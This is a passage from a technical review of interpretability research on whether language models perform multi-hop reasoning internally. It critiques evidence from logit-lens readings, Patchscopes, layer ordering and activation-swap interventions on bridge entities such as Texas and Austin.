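The number of predictors is a more serious problem for Shalev and colleagues' finding that the countries' middle-layer scores predicted the final scores better. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, they compared 117 countries with nine digits. Suppose a final score depends equally on 20 independent features of the hidden state, and each logit is a random mixture of them. Nine logits would then explain 45% of the variation on average, while 117 would explain all of it, even if they belonged to unrelated words. *What do your logits know?* (2026)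 notes that earlier work with the logit lens and the tuned lens shows that middle-layer logits do contain more information than the model's prediction requires.

A longer list also adds error, because each regression had to estimate its weights from only about 374 prompts. Under standard assumptions, estimating 117 weights would make the squared prediction error about 46% larger than with perfectly known weights, compared with 3% for nine predictors. The countries did better despite this added error, so they must have provided considerably more information, although not necessarily because they are countries. The comparison would be fairer for capitals, where the two lists should be nearly the same length, but the study reports it only as an average over all question types.

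Carrying states forward could explain this result in combination with the longer list, since 117 readings would recover more of what the state carries forward. It does not explain the result by itself, because the best predictor of a final answer's score should then usually be that answer's own score in the middle layers.

### The matching order and the invented names

Shalev and colleagues anticipate part of the objection with their banana example. The matching order is good evidence against independent activations, because unrelated scores would almost never put ten pairs in the same order.

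Activations with a common cause are still statistically dependent. In the example with three countries, the order matches perfectly at β = 0, because the same evidence that ranks France above Italy also ranks Paris above Rome. A longer matching list is stronger evidence that something connects the two sets, but no matter how long the list is, it doesn't show what the connection is.

A simpler common cause is popularity. Well-known countries and their capitals might both score highly whoever the question is about. Yang and colleagues treat a related effect as a shortcut, in which the model gives a frequent answer such as "United States" regardless of the subject. Popularity could produce a matching order in the averages, but its effect is the same for every person asked about, so it could not produce a high R².

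The test with invented people is a better reply, because links between a particular person and an answer cannot explain why the regressions still worked. But the surnames may still suggest countries.

Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, asked language models to choose a person's nationality from 99 options given only the person's name. The language models did better than six models trained specifically for this task, and when they chose the wrong country, it was often in the right region. Knowing the region is often enough to get the first digit of a country's calling code right.

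The list of invented people makes this more of a concern. Of the 100 names, 20 have the surnames Garcia, Lopez, Ramirez, Sanchez or Perez, and most of the others sound English. Suppose an answer's score is two standard deviations higher for the Spanish surnames than for the rest. A regression that captured only this difference would reach an R² of 0.39. The study does not report results separately for the two groups, so we can't tell how much of the fit comes from this contrast.

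The model may well infer a country from "Ramirez" and then look up its calling code, which would be a two-step computation. But the result would fit equally well if the surname raised the scores of Mexico and of the digit 5 separately.

### Observational checks

Researchers could rule out several of these explanations without changing anything inside the model. The easiest check is the missing control with 117 unrelated tokens, which should be about as common in text as the country names. One such set could do well by chance, so researchers should draw a hundred and see where the countries' score falls among theirs. Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precisely defined target, even a well-designed metric can validate structure that is no better than a random baseline. If animal names reached an R² of 0.80 where countries reach 0.86, R² would be poor evidence for distributional reasoning.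 The result would not refute distributional reasoning, because the animal scores might pick up information about countries indirectly. To compare countries with digits, researchers could draw nine countries at random, so that both regressions have nine inputs.

A test of the matching order should compute the correlation within each prompt, leaving out the top country and its answer. In the example where the model follows one country per run, this leaves two capitals, which are tied in 70% of runs, in the right order in 20% and in the wrong order in 10%. Counting ties as zero, the mean correlation is 0.1. If the model carried all three candidates with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the remaining two would be in the right order every time, and the mean would be 1. The test should also subtract each token's average score over all prompts, to remove the effect of popularity, and exclude countries that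 share an answer token, as France, Italy and Spain do for calling codes. A high correlation after these steps would be good evidence that several candidates are active in the same prompt, though they could still have a common cause.

Direct associations are harder to exclude, but Yang and colleagues showed how to reduce them. They built a set of two-hop questions from well-known facts and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded subjects whose names give the answer away, such as the University of Washington, and did not count questions that a model still answered correctly when the subject was missing. Without these precautions, models' measured ability to combine two facts was about three times as high, so direct associations and guesses affect how often models are right.

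Only 166 of the 7,232 remaining questions have a country as the intermediate answer, which is too few for a regression to estimate 117 weights reliably. Among the celebrity questions, 372 of the 468 about Urdu names pass the document check in Dolma, compared with 12 about calling codes and none about capitals. The regression would therefore need new facts about countries, preferably with subjects whose names do not suggest where they come from.

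Memorised answers, surnames, popularity and the number of predictors would be much less plausible explanations if the agreement held up under all of these checks. A general "country of X" property that affects both sets of scores would still fit the data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in its study of chained questions. It uses probes to test whether a model encodes the bridge entities, and a separate intervention to test whether the model relies on them.

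## Does the order in which answers appear show step-by-step reasoning?

If a model finds the country first and then uses it to find the capital, the country should be available in a lower layer than the capital. Many researchers reason in the other direction, concluding that if the bridge entity (here, the country) becomes decodable in lower layers than the final answer, the model must have computed it first.

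In the model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity already has a high probability by layer 5 at the word for the first relation. The probability of the final answer starts to rise above that layer, at the word for the second relation. The paper conjectures from this order that the layer-5 state may hold information about the bridge entity that the second step needs.

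### What the inference assumes

A reading method shows when an answer becomes detectable, which may be some layers after the model computed it. Let c be the layer at which the model computes an answer and d the delay before the method detects it. For a bridge entity B and a final answer F, the observed gap is

(c_F + d_F) − (c_B + d_B) = (c_F − c_B) + (d_F − d_B)

An answer may become readable some layers after the model computes it. The order in which two answers appear therefore reliably shows the order in which they were computed only if their delays differ by less than the observed gap. Suppose a model computes Texas at layer 10 and uses it to compute Austin at layer 14. If Texas takes eight layers to become readable and Austin takes one, Austin appears at layer 15 and Texas at layer 18, although the model worked in steps. If the model instead computes both at layer 10 from the same evidence,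 and Texas takes two layers to become readable and Austin takes six, Texas appears at layer 12 and Austin at layer 16, as if the model had worked in steps.

The logit lens probably shows the bridge entity and the final answer with different delays, because it displays words in the form the model uses for output. The final answer has to take that form by the last layer, but the bridge entity never has to. An answer can also appear before the model has computed it, if a reading matches the answer by chance or if Patchscopes supplies information that the hidden state lacked.

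Even a perfect reading method would not rule out a common cause, because a model could find the country first and never use it.

### Final answers that appear first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found cases with the opposite order. They tested GPT-J-6B (28 layers) and Llama 3-8B (32 layers) on MQuAKE. Its questions have up to four hops, and every intermediate fact is labelled. They analysed the questions that a model answered correctly both as a whole and one hop at a time.

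They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, using a prompt that lists names followed by short descriptions, and repeated each reading three times. They did this at the last token of the subject's name, where the first bridge entity should appear if the model reasons step by step, and at the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. The table shows the average of the lowest layer at which each entity appeared.

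| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appears more than a layer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. In the other five rows, the first bridge entity comes first on average, but on three-hop questions the final answer appears before the second bridge entity in both models (4.64 against 7.41 in Llama 3, and 5.05 against 5.24 in GPT-J).

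These averages cover different sets of questions, because a question counts toward an entity's average only if that entity becomes readable in it. For Llama 3, the researchers therefore also compared the layers within single questions, using only those in which both the first bridge entity and the final answer were readable. The final answer appeared at a lower layer than the first bridge entity in 37% of the 258 two-hop questions, 46% of the 185 three-hop questions and 70% of the 116 four-hop questions.

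The paper's main text reports no inversion in two-hop questions. This is true of the averages, but more than a third of the individual questions show it. Either Llama 3 often departs from the expected order even with two hops, or the method often gets the order wrong.

### How noisy are the early readings?

Layer 4 is very early for a four-step chain to finish, since it leaves roughly one layer for each step. The reading more likely reflects a direct association or a mistake.

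Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the nearly random text Patchscopes can produce from low layers may mention the right country or city by coincidence. To reduce this problem, they measured how similar each generated text was to the original question and discarded the least similar 90%, either across the whole dataset or within each question. Milder filters changed little. In the four-hop Llama 3 case, the final answer appeared earlier by 1.37 layers without a filter, by 0.78 with the filter within questions, and by 0.17 with the filter across the dataset.

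Similarity to the question is an indirect test for coincidence. A text about the United States could resemble a question about an American company and name the correct country even if the hidden state didn't contain that answer. The paper does not report how often Patchscopes produces the final answer to a different question of the same type, which would measure the rate of chance matches more directly.

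The rate matters because the lowest layer is very sensitive to false matches. Suppose an answer really becomes readable at layer 15, but each of the 15 layers below has a 10% chance of a false match. The average lowest layer would then be about 7, or about 4 if the chance were 20%. An answer with a common name would therefore seem to appear earlier than one with a rare name, even if the model found both at the same layer. If longer questions end more often in common answers, such as countries or languages, false matches would also make inversion more frequent as the number of hops grows.

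### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues take the early answers to be real and explain them with their probabilistic recall-and-extract framework. In this account, the MLPs in lower layers recall many facts that fit the context, including facts about later hops, and attention in higher layers selects the one that answers the question. The final answer can therefore be recalled before the model has worked through the earlier hops. The researchers compare this early recall to intuition, which can influence a judgement without being part of the reasoning.

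They write the probability of the final answer as a sum over routes. For a question with n hops, a subject e₀ and a final answer eₙ, it is approximately

P(stepwise) × P(e₁ | e₀) × … × P(eₙ | eₙ₋₁) + P(direct) × P(eₙ | direct) + other routes

The first two terms are the parallel routes of the Dallas example. Under the formula, a direct route might matter more for longer questions because the stepwise route has more steps that can fail. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, the stepwise route succeeds 81% of the time with two hops and 66% with four, while the direct route has only one step. However, the study does not estimate the probabilities of the routes, so the formula helps organise the findings but does not test them.

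The study does include an intervention. The researchers ran each question once normally and once with random noise added to the subject's vectors. They then repeated the normal run with one internal state replaced by its value from the noisy run, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The two runs differ only in the subject, so the replacement damages only the information about the subject in that state.

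In GPT-J, damaging low-layer states at the last token of the question had a stronger effect than damaging the subject position, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, damaging those states had a much weaker effect than damaging the subject position. This fits the inversion results poorly, because Llama 3's averages show the final answer before the first bridge entity even though these states have relatively little influence on its output. The states matter more in GPT-J, but there the first bridge entity comes first in all three averages.

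The intervention also can't isolate an early answer, because the damaged state may contain other information about the subject that the model needs later. Liu and colleagues call their interpretation of early recall a hypothesis and note that they tested only fairly small models.

Their results still weaken the case for inferring step-by-step reasoning from the order in which answers appear. If Patchscopes is accurate, Llama 3 often has the final answer available before the first bridge entity. If Patchscopes is inaccurate in low layers, its readings of where bridge entities first appear are also unreliable, including the readings that earlier studies took as evidence for steps. Stepwise reasoning remains possible either way, since a model could recall a likely answer at layer 4 and still work through the hops in later layers.

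### Questions without a readable intermediate answer

Some questions have no order to compare because the intermediate answer never appears. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested Llama 3 (3B) on 18 two-step tasks. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input but did not state the relation in words, so it might contain only film titles and years. They used the logit lens to analyse the 12 tasks where the model got at least ten questions right both as a whole and one step at a time.

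Tasks can show one of two signatures. In the compositional signature, the intermediate answer becomes readable before the final answer, as when the model translates a word's antonym. In the direct signature, the final answer appears without a readable intermediate, as when the model gives the birth year of a film's director. Tasks with the same structure can show different signatures. When the model had to add a number and double the result, the signature depended on whether the number added was 10 or 100.

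The signature was only weakly related to how well the model did. Across tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the readability of the intermediate answer had an r² of 0.22 (r² is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. With only 12 tasks, 0.22 is compatible with anything from no relation to an r² of about 0.67, so the data do little to settle how strongly the two are related.

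When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately, they found readable intermediate answers in many of Llama 3's wrong responses, so a model can evidently have the right intermediate answer in readable form and still fail. Across all tasks together, the intermediate answer seemed clearer when the final answer was right, but they attribute that difference mainly to the mix of tasks.

A much better predictor was the geometry of the model's word vectors. For each task, the researchers looked for a single vector **t** that leads from any input to its final answer:

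input vector + **t** ≈ output vector of the final answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted **t** on 100 examples and used the rest to measure how closely the result pointed in the right direction. The better this worked for a task, the less readable the intermediate answer was, with an r² of 0.65 and an average of 0.66 over five models. They suggest that training leaves some two-step relations represented so simply that the model can go straight from input to answer.

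The correlation could instead come from how Llama 3 splits numbers into tokens. Each token holds up to three digits, so the first token of most directors' birth years is something like 193 or 194. If these tokens have similar output vectors, a single **t** that points to their average would score well for every film, even if it captured nothing about the film. Researchers could check this by pairing each film with the wrong year. The correlation would be more convincing if this made the fit much worse.

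### Swapping one antonym for another

In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the readable intermediate answers affect the output. They used pairs of tasks that mostly share a first step but differ in the second, such as translating an antonym into Spanish or into German. They took the hidden state where the antonym was most readable in a German run on one word and inserted it into a Spanish run on another word. If the later layers use the inserted antonym, its Spanish translation should become more likely, even though neither run would normally produce that word.

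The translation of the inserted antonym became more likely. Its score rose by 0.20 on average, on what appears to be a scale of reciprocal rank, where 1 means first place. This is good evidence that the model translated the antonym it was given. However, the original answer's score fell by 0.95, so the swap was much better at removing the old answer than at installing the new one. The score of the inserted antonym's German translation also rose, by 0.24, which means that the state carried something about the German task or its answer.

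The effects were smaller for questions about the chief executive or headquarters of a product's company and, within those tasks, for questions with a direct signature. This supports the distinction between the two signatures, but the comparison favoured the compositional one. The researchers always inserted the state at layer 18 and at the same relative position in the question, because intermediate answers were typically most readable there. If the model finds some directors or companies elsewhere, this intervention could miss them for the same reason the logit lens did.

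### What does a missing signal mean?

If the logit lens doesn't show a director, that is evidence that the model answered directly only if the lens usually detects the directors that the model uses. Suppose a model answers 100 film questions, 50 by first identifying the director and 50 directly, and the lens never shows a director that the model didn't use. If the lens detects 90% of the directors that the model uses, 55 questions will show no director, and the model will have used one in only five of those (9%). If it detects just 20%, 90 questions will show no director, and the model will have used one in 40 of those (44%). Nobody has measured this detection rate for film directors, so we can't say which case is closer to the truth.

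There are several reasons to expect a low rate. Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each answer by its first token, so the lens could detect Martin Scorsese only through the token "Martin". A model might represent the director as a particular person, with a nationality and a birth year, even when it is not about to write his first name. An antonym is usually one ordinary word, which suits the logit lens much better. The lens can also miss information in a different coordinate system, as it did with the word "plasma" in GPT-2.

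The results depend on the method used to read the intermediate answers as well as on the model. When Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes, they found broadly similar signatures, but the r² with the geometry of the word vectors fell from 0.65 to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to these intermediate answers. They also note, as a limitation, that current methods decode only some of the relevant structure.

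Researchers could estimate the lens's detection rate by taking questions for which an intervention has already shown that the model uses the intermediate answer and counting how often the lens finds that answer. They would need to do this separately for people, countries and ordinary words, because the rate for antonyms may be a poor predictor of the rate for directors.

### What accuracy alone can show

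Some evidence about steps does not require reading hidden states. Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions a model gets wrong even though it can answer each step separately. Averaged over four tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. Part of the gap may come from prompts that never stated the task, since it narrowed faster with model size when the researchers added an instruction.

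The gap is still large in MQuAKE, where the questions do state the task. Calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts, the gap for Llama 3-8B is 41% on two-hop questions and 59% on both three-hop and four-hop questions. For GPT-J, it is 56% on two-hop questions, 73% on three-hop questions and 81% on four-hop questions.

If a model ran the same lookups it uses for separate questions and passed each result on without loss, there would be no gap. The gap therefore rules out perfectly reliable steps, but the model could still be reasoning in steps that often fail, or answering directly and able to do so for only some questions.

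Correct answers are more informative when the model can't have learned them directly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked two-hop questions about them. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed to combine two invented facts. No training text could have linked the invented subject with the final answer, so the successes are strong evidence that models can combine facts without writing down the intermediate answer. They do not show how the models represented the intermediate answer, which may have been only a general association with a country.

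Researchers now use longer questions to test how many steps a model can take without writing them out. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt reported a preliminary result that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 did little better than chance on three-hop questions without written reasoning. One example is to name the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of cadmium. Greenblatt thought language models were particularly bad at chaining facts recalled from memory.

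Newer results are much better, though they come from other tasks. On a lookup benchmark in *Think Fast* (2026), the best models reliably followed data through five or six hops without written reasoning. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...* (September 2026) informally compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. The interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response.

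Four of the questions form a useful series. They all ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one a capital city's airport is named after. The answer is always the same, but each version adds a step to finding the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
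| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

If Astra had guessed the element from the end of the question, its accuracy should not have depended on how the question identified the city. Because Einstein's birthplace is well known, the last drop suggests that the extra step caused the difficulty, although a longer question may also be harder to parse. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip some steps but thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions.

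These scores suggest that Astra can chain several facts without writing anything down, but they do not show where in the model the steps happen or whether they happen one after another. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs a hidden state through the same layers more than once, and suspects that this helps it retrieve facts repeatedly. In such a model, a bridge entity that appears in a high layer on one pass could feed a final answer that appears in a lower layer on the next. To infer steps from the order of the readings, researchers would have to record the pass as well as the layer.

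## What happens to the final answer when the intermediate answer is changed?

Readings from different layers can show that a model had Texas available before it answered "Austin", but not that Texas affected the answer. To test whether it did, researchers strengthen, remove or replace the intermediate answer inside the model without changing the prompt.

If removing Texas makes the model lose the right answer, then Texas was necessary in that run. If adding Texas to a run that would otherwise have gone wrong produces "Austin", then Texas was sufficient, given everything else in the run. A swap tests routing, which here means whether the second step returns the capital of whatever state it receives. Replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento" specifically.

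The results depend on β, the share of the final score that comes through the intermediate answer. In the invented example below, Austin starts with a score of 6 and Sacramento with 0, while Phoenix always scores 1.

| Share of Austin's score that comes through Texas | Texas 50% stronger | Texas removed | California in place of Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Austin 9 | Austin 0 | Austin 0, Sacramento 6 |
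| Two thirds | Austin 8 | Austin 2 | Austin 2, Sacramento 4 |
| One third | Austin 7 | Austin 4 | Austin 4, Sacramento 2 |
| None | Austin 6 | Austin 6 | Austin 6, Sacramento 0 |

If two thirds of Austin's score comes through Texas, removing Texas still leaves Austin ahead of Phoenix. Texas is therefore not necessary for the answer, although it normally supplies most of the score. If only one third comes through Texas, swapping Texas for another state leaves Austin in first place even though the model does use Texas. Researchers who record only the top answer will miss Texas's contribution in both cases.

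### Strengthening the intermediate answer

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The intermediate answer, or bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder, and the final answer is his mother, Lula.

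"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" uses an entity recall score to test the first hop, such as from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder. The score is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the phrase. The paper compares the original phrase's score with the score after changing the song to "Thriller" or changing "the singer" to "a plagiarist". At the best layer, the original phrase scored higher than the one with a different song in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. It scored higher than the one with a different relation in 63% and 76% of cases, respectively. Chance would give 50%. These results show that the bridge entity read from the model depends on the prompt, but not that the model uses it.

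The test of the second hop was an intervention. It relied on a consistency score, which compares the model's output for the two-hop prompt with its output for the simpler prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two output distributions and H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, then

consistency = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

A higher score means the outputs are more alike. Because the score compares the model's outputs with each other, it also works when the model has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother.

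Yang and colleagues moved the hidden state h of one layer in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

h(α) = h + α∇recall(h)

They then calculated whether consistency starts to rise or fall as α increases from zero. At the best layers, it rose for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model, where chance is again 50%. So the evidence for the second hop, unlike that for the first, did not get stronger in larger models.

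When the researchers changed the song, both hops succeeded in up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model. They compare this with the 25% expected if both tests were at chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the joint result adds little to the separate results.

The results varied widely between types of question. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, strengthening the intermediate answer (the country) raised consistency in 82% to 89% of prompts, depending on the model. But in each model, only five to ten of the 52 question types exceeded 80%.

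The method also records only the sign of the change, so a prompt where the bridge entity has a tiny influence counts as much as one where it decides the answer. The direction that favours "Stevie" may carry other information, such as a general association with American musicians. Raising a different musician's name by the same amount would show how much of the effect is specific to Stevie Wonder. However, Yang and colleagues tested only one layer and one route at a time, and note that their rates may therefore be a lower bound.

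### Removing it

In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the intermediate answer from the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B as the models processed two-hop questions from MQuAKE. At the last token of the question, they lowered the intermediate answer's logit lens scores to the lowest score of any token in the vocabulary and left all other scores unchanged. They then calculated the hidden state that would come closest to producing these scores and ran the rest of the model from it. They conclude from the resulting change in the probability of the final answer that the intermediate answer plays a causal role.

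This edit generally cannot lower one token's score without changing others, because a hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B has only 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The calculation therefore finds the best compromise. Averaged over the vocabulary, this moves a token's own score only about 13% of the intended distance (4,096 divided by 32,000), and it also shifts the scores of tokens with similar output vectors. An edit aimed at France would probably change the scores of other countries too. If the final answer stayed the same after such an edit, that would not show that the model didn't need France to produce it.

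In a second experiment, Li and colleagues ran the model on the two-hop question and on its second step alone, such as "the head of state of France". They replaced the output of one attention or MLP module in the two-hop run with the same module's output from the second-step run, and looked for large increases in the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the outputs of attention modules around layers 18 and 19 was most effective. An advantage of this method is that it uses outputs the model really produces. However, a model given "the head of state of France" may already have computed "Emmanuel Macron" by layer 18, so the replacement could supply the final answer along with the intermediate one.

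In their analysis of errors, Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The correct answer is England, the home of association football, but the model answered Italy. They attribute the error to a shortcut, a direct association between Chinaglia and his own nationality. The sport was readable in the middle layers, but the signal for it peaked much lower than when the question named the sport.

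### Running a state through the lower layers again

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied why models fail two-hop questions when they know both facts. They built 82,020 questions and, for each of six models, removed those that the model could answer without the subject or without the first relation. They then used Patchscopes to locate the bridge entity and the final answer in the model's layers. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at 11.9 when it failed. This suggested that the model sometimes finds the bridge entity only after the layers that store the second fact.

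To test this, they developed back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same position in a lower layer, so the model processed it a second time. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position.

The researchers counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. If each independently had a 0.2% chance of giving the right answer by accident, 63% of the failures would count as corrected. Real attempts are not independent. The number of combinations also does not explain the differences between models, since Pythia 6.9B reached 66% with 32 layers and Llama 3 70B only 58% with 80. But it would help to know how often back-patching produces some other specific answer of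 the same type. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet practical, because only some combinations work.

The saved state also contains everything the model has computed at that position, not just the bridge entity. Back-patching therefore supports the claim that the second step takes the bridge entity as its input less strongly than the claim that some questions need more layers.

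The same study also blocked attention from the last token to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time. This can show that the last token depends on information from that position, but not which information. The researchers report detecting important information moving between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases. A case counted if the blocking or either of two reading methods gave a positive result, so these figures do not measure how often the blocking alone changed the answer.

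### Swapping one intermediate answer for another

The Dallas experiment is a much more specific test. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in a replacement model, which imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku with millions of components called features. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, so they could sort features into groups for Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin". They then changed these groups in the original model.

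Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give an answer that was not a capital. Replacing Texas with California made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the second step used the result of the first, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state.

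The swap does not rule out the direct route from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues also found. A model can use both routes and still switch to Sacramento, as in the second row of the table at the start of this section. The result shows that the stepwise route can override the direct one when the swap is as strong as the researchers made it, but not how much each route normally contributes.

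Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as selected successes. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that some of the effects their interventions have on other features follow automatically from holding earlier layers fixed. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important confirmation.

Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated this kind of swap on many more questions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first developed the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the last layer, at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 pieces of text. The result is a matrix J, which goes into the formula for the logit lens:

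lens(h) = softmax(W · normalise(Jh))

The ordinary logit lens is the case where J changes nothing. With J included, each token has a direction in a layer's hidden state that typically makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was readable in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the hidden state and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

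They then used 50 two-hop prompts and chose each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers checked that the original intermediate answer appeared in the lens before they swapped it, so these rates are probably best read as applying only to questions where it does.

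The spider direction might partly encode the answer "8", in which case swapping it could change the final answer without any second step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two swaps took effect. If the spider direction worked only because it encoded part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which supports a second step between the intermediate answer and the final one.

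Another experiment tested whether different second steps can use the same intermediate state. In prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, for example, the researchers replaced the state for France with the one for China. Across 16 relations and several categories, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The prompts named the original item, so the experiment tested only the second step.

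Changing the intermediate answer worked best for countries and worst for number words, apparently because countries appeared much more strongly in the lens. Yang and colleagues also found an advantage for countries in their later study of shortcuts, so good results for countries may be weak evidence about other kinds of intermediate answer.

These swaps are much stronger evidence for sequential hops than Khandelwal and Pavlick's antonym swap, which was far better at removing the old answer than at producing the new one.

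### Models that researchers train themselves

A commercial model may have learned an answer in ways nobody can trace. Researchers can avoid this by training a small model on invented facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about made-up entities and some two-hop questions, and held out other two-hop questions for testing.

They then replaced the layer-5 state that represented the bridge entity in a two-hop question with a state from a different fact about the same entity. For example, if "Paris" is the bridge entity in a question about a writer's birthplace, the new state might come from a fact about a museum's location. The second step should still work if it uses a general representation of Paris, but not if it depends on details about the writer. They also replaced the state that represented the second relation with one from a question with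 a different answer, so that this state could not already contain the correct answer.

Early in training, the replacement usually made the model's answer wrong. Later, the answer usually stayed correct, and this improvement coincided with better performance on new two-hop questions. Replacing the state with random noise reduced accuracy, so the model's answers did depend on that position. These results suggest that the model used a representation of the bridge entity and that this representation had become largely independent of the fact that produced it.

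*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* extended this approach to questions with up to four hops. With 500 invented people and 20 relations, a small GPT-2 model needed about 100 times as many training questions to learn four hops as to learn two. The researchers probed the model and also replaced hidden states at the last position of a question with states from a different question. They conclude from both that the model finds each successive bridge entity in a higher layer.

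Such models show what a transformer can learn when the training questions require it, but a language model trained on ordinary text may use a different method for questions about spiders or state capitals.

### Readable answers that the model does not use

Interventions also give direct examples of intermediate answers that can be decoded but have no measurable effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. The language's name could be decoded about equally often in all four tasks.

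Swapping Spanish for French in the hidden states at the question made the model answer that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages. The readable word "Spanish" would correlate perfectly with the Spanish continuation here, even though changing the word's representation did not affect the continuation.

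An accurate intermediate answer can also be present because the first step worked, even if no second step follows. The transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* knew both facts needed for certain two-hop questions, but consistently failed them if the second fact had never been the second step of a training question. The researchers found that the lower layers still represented the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had not learned to look up the second fact from a hidden state. When they trained only the upper layers to do so, the model answered many more of these questions.

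Even when a model uses an intermediate answer, a highly accurate probe for that answer could rely mostly on information that has little influence on the final answer. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the intermediate answers to 90 two-hop prompts and split each probe's direction into a combination of at most 25 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone produced the expected answer in 61% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%.

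### Does the second candidate matter?

The successful swaps are evidence that the model reasons in sequential hops, but they do not show that it carries several candidates in parallel. Suppose the country scores are 6 for France, 4 for Italy and 2 for Spain, and a researcher swaps the scores of France and Italy. If the second step processes all three countries, Rome gets 6, Paris 4 and Madrid 2. If it processes only the highest-scoring country, Rome gets 6 and the other capitals get nothing. "Rome" is the top answer in both cases.

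A sharper test would raise only the score of the second-ranked country, Italy, while leaving France in first place. If the model carries both candidates forward in parallel, Rome's score should rise and Paris's should stay the same. If the second step uses only the leading country, neither capital's score should change until Italy overtakes France, at which point the answer should switch to Rome.

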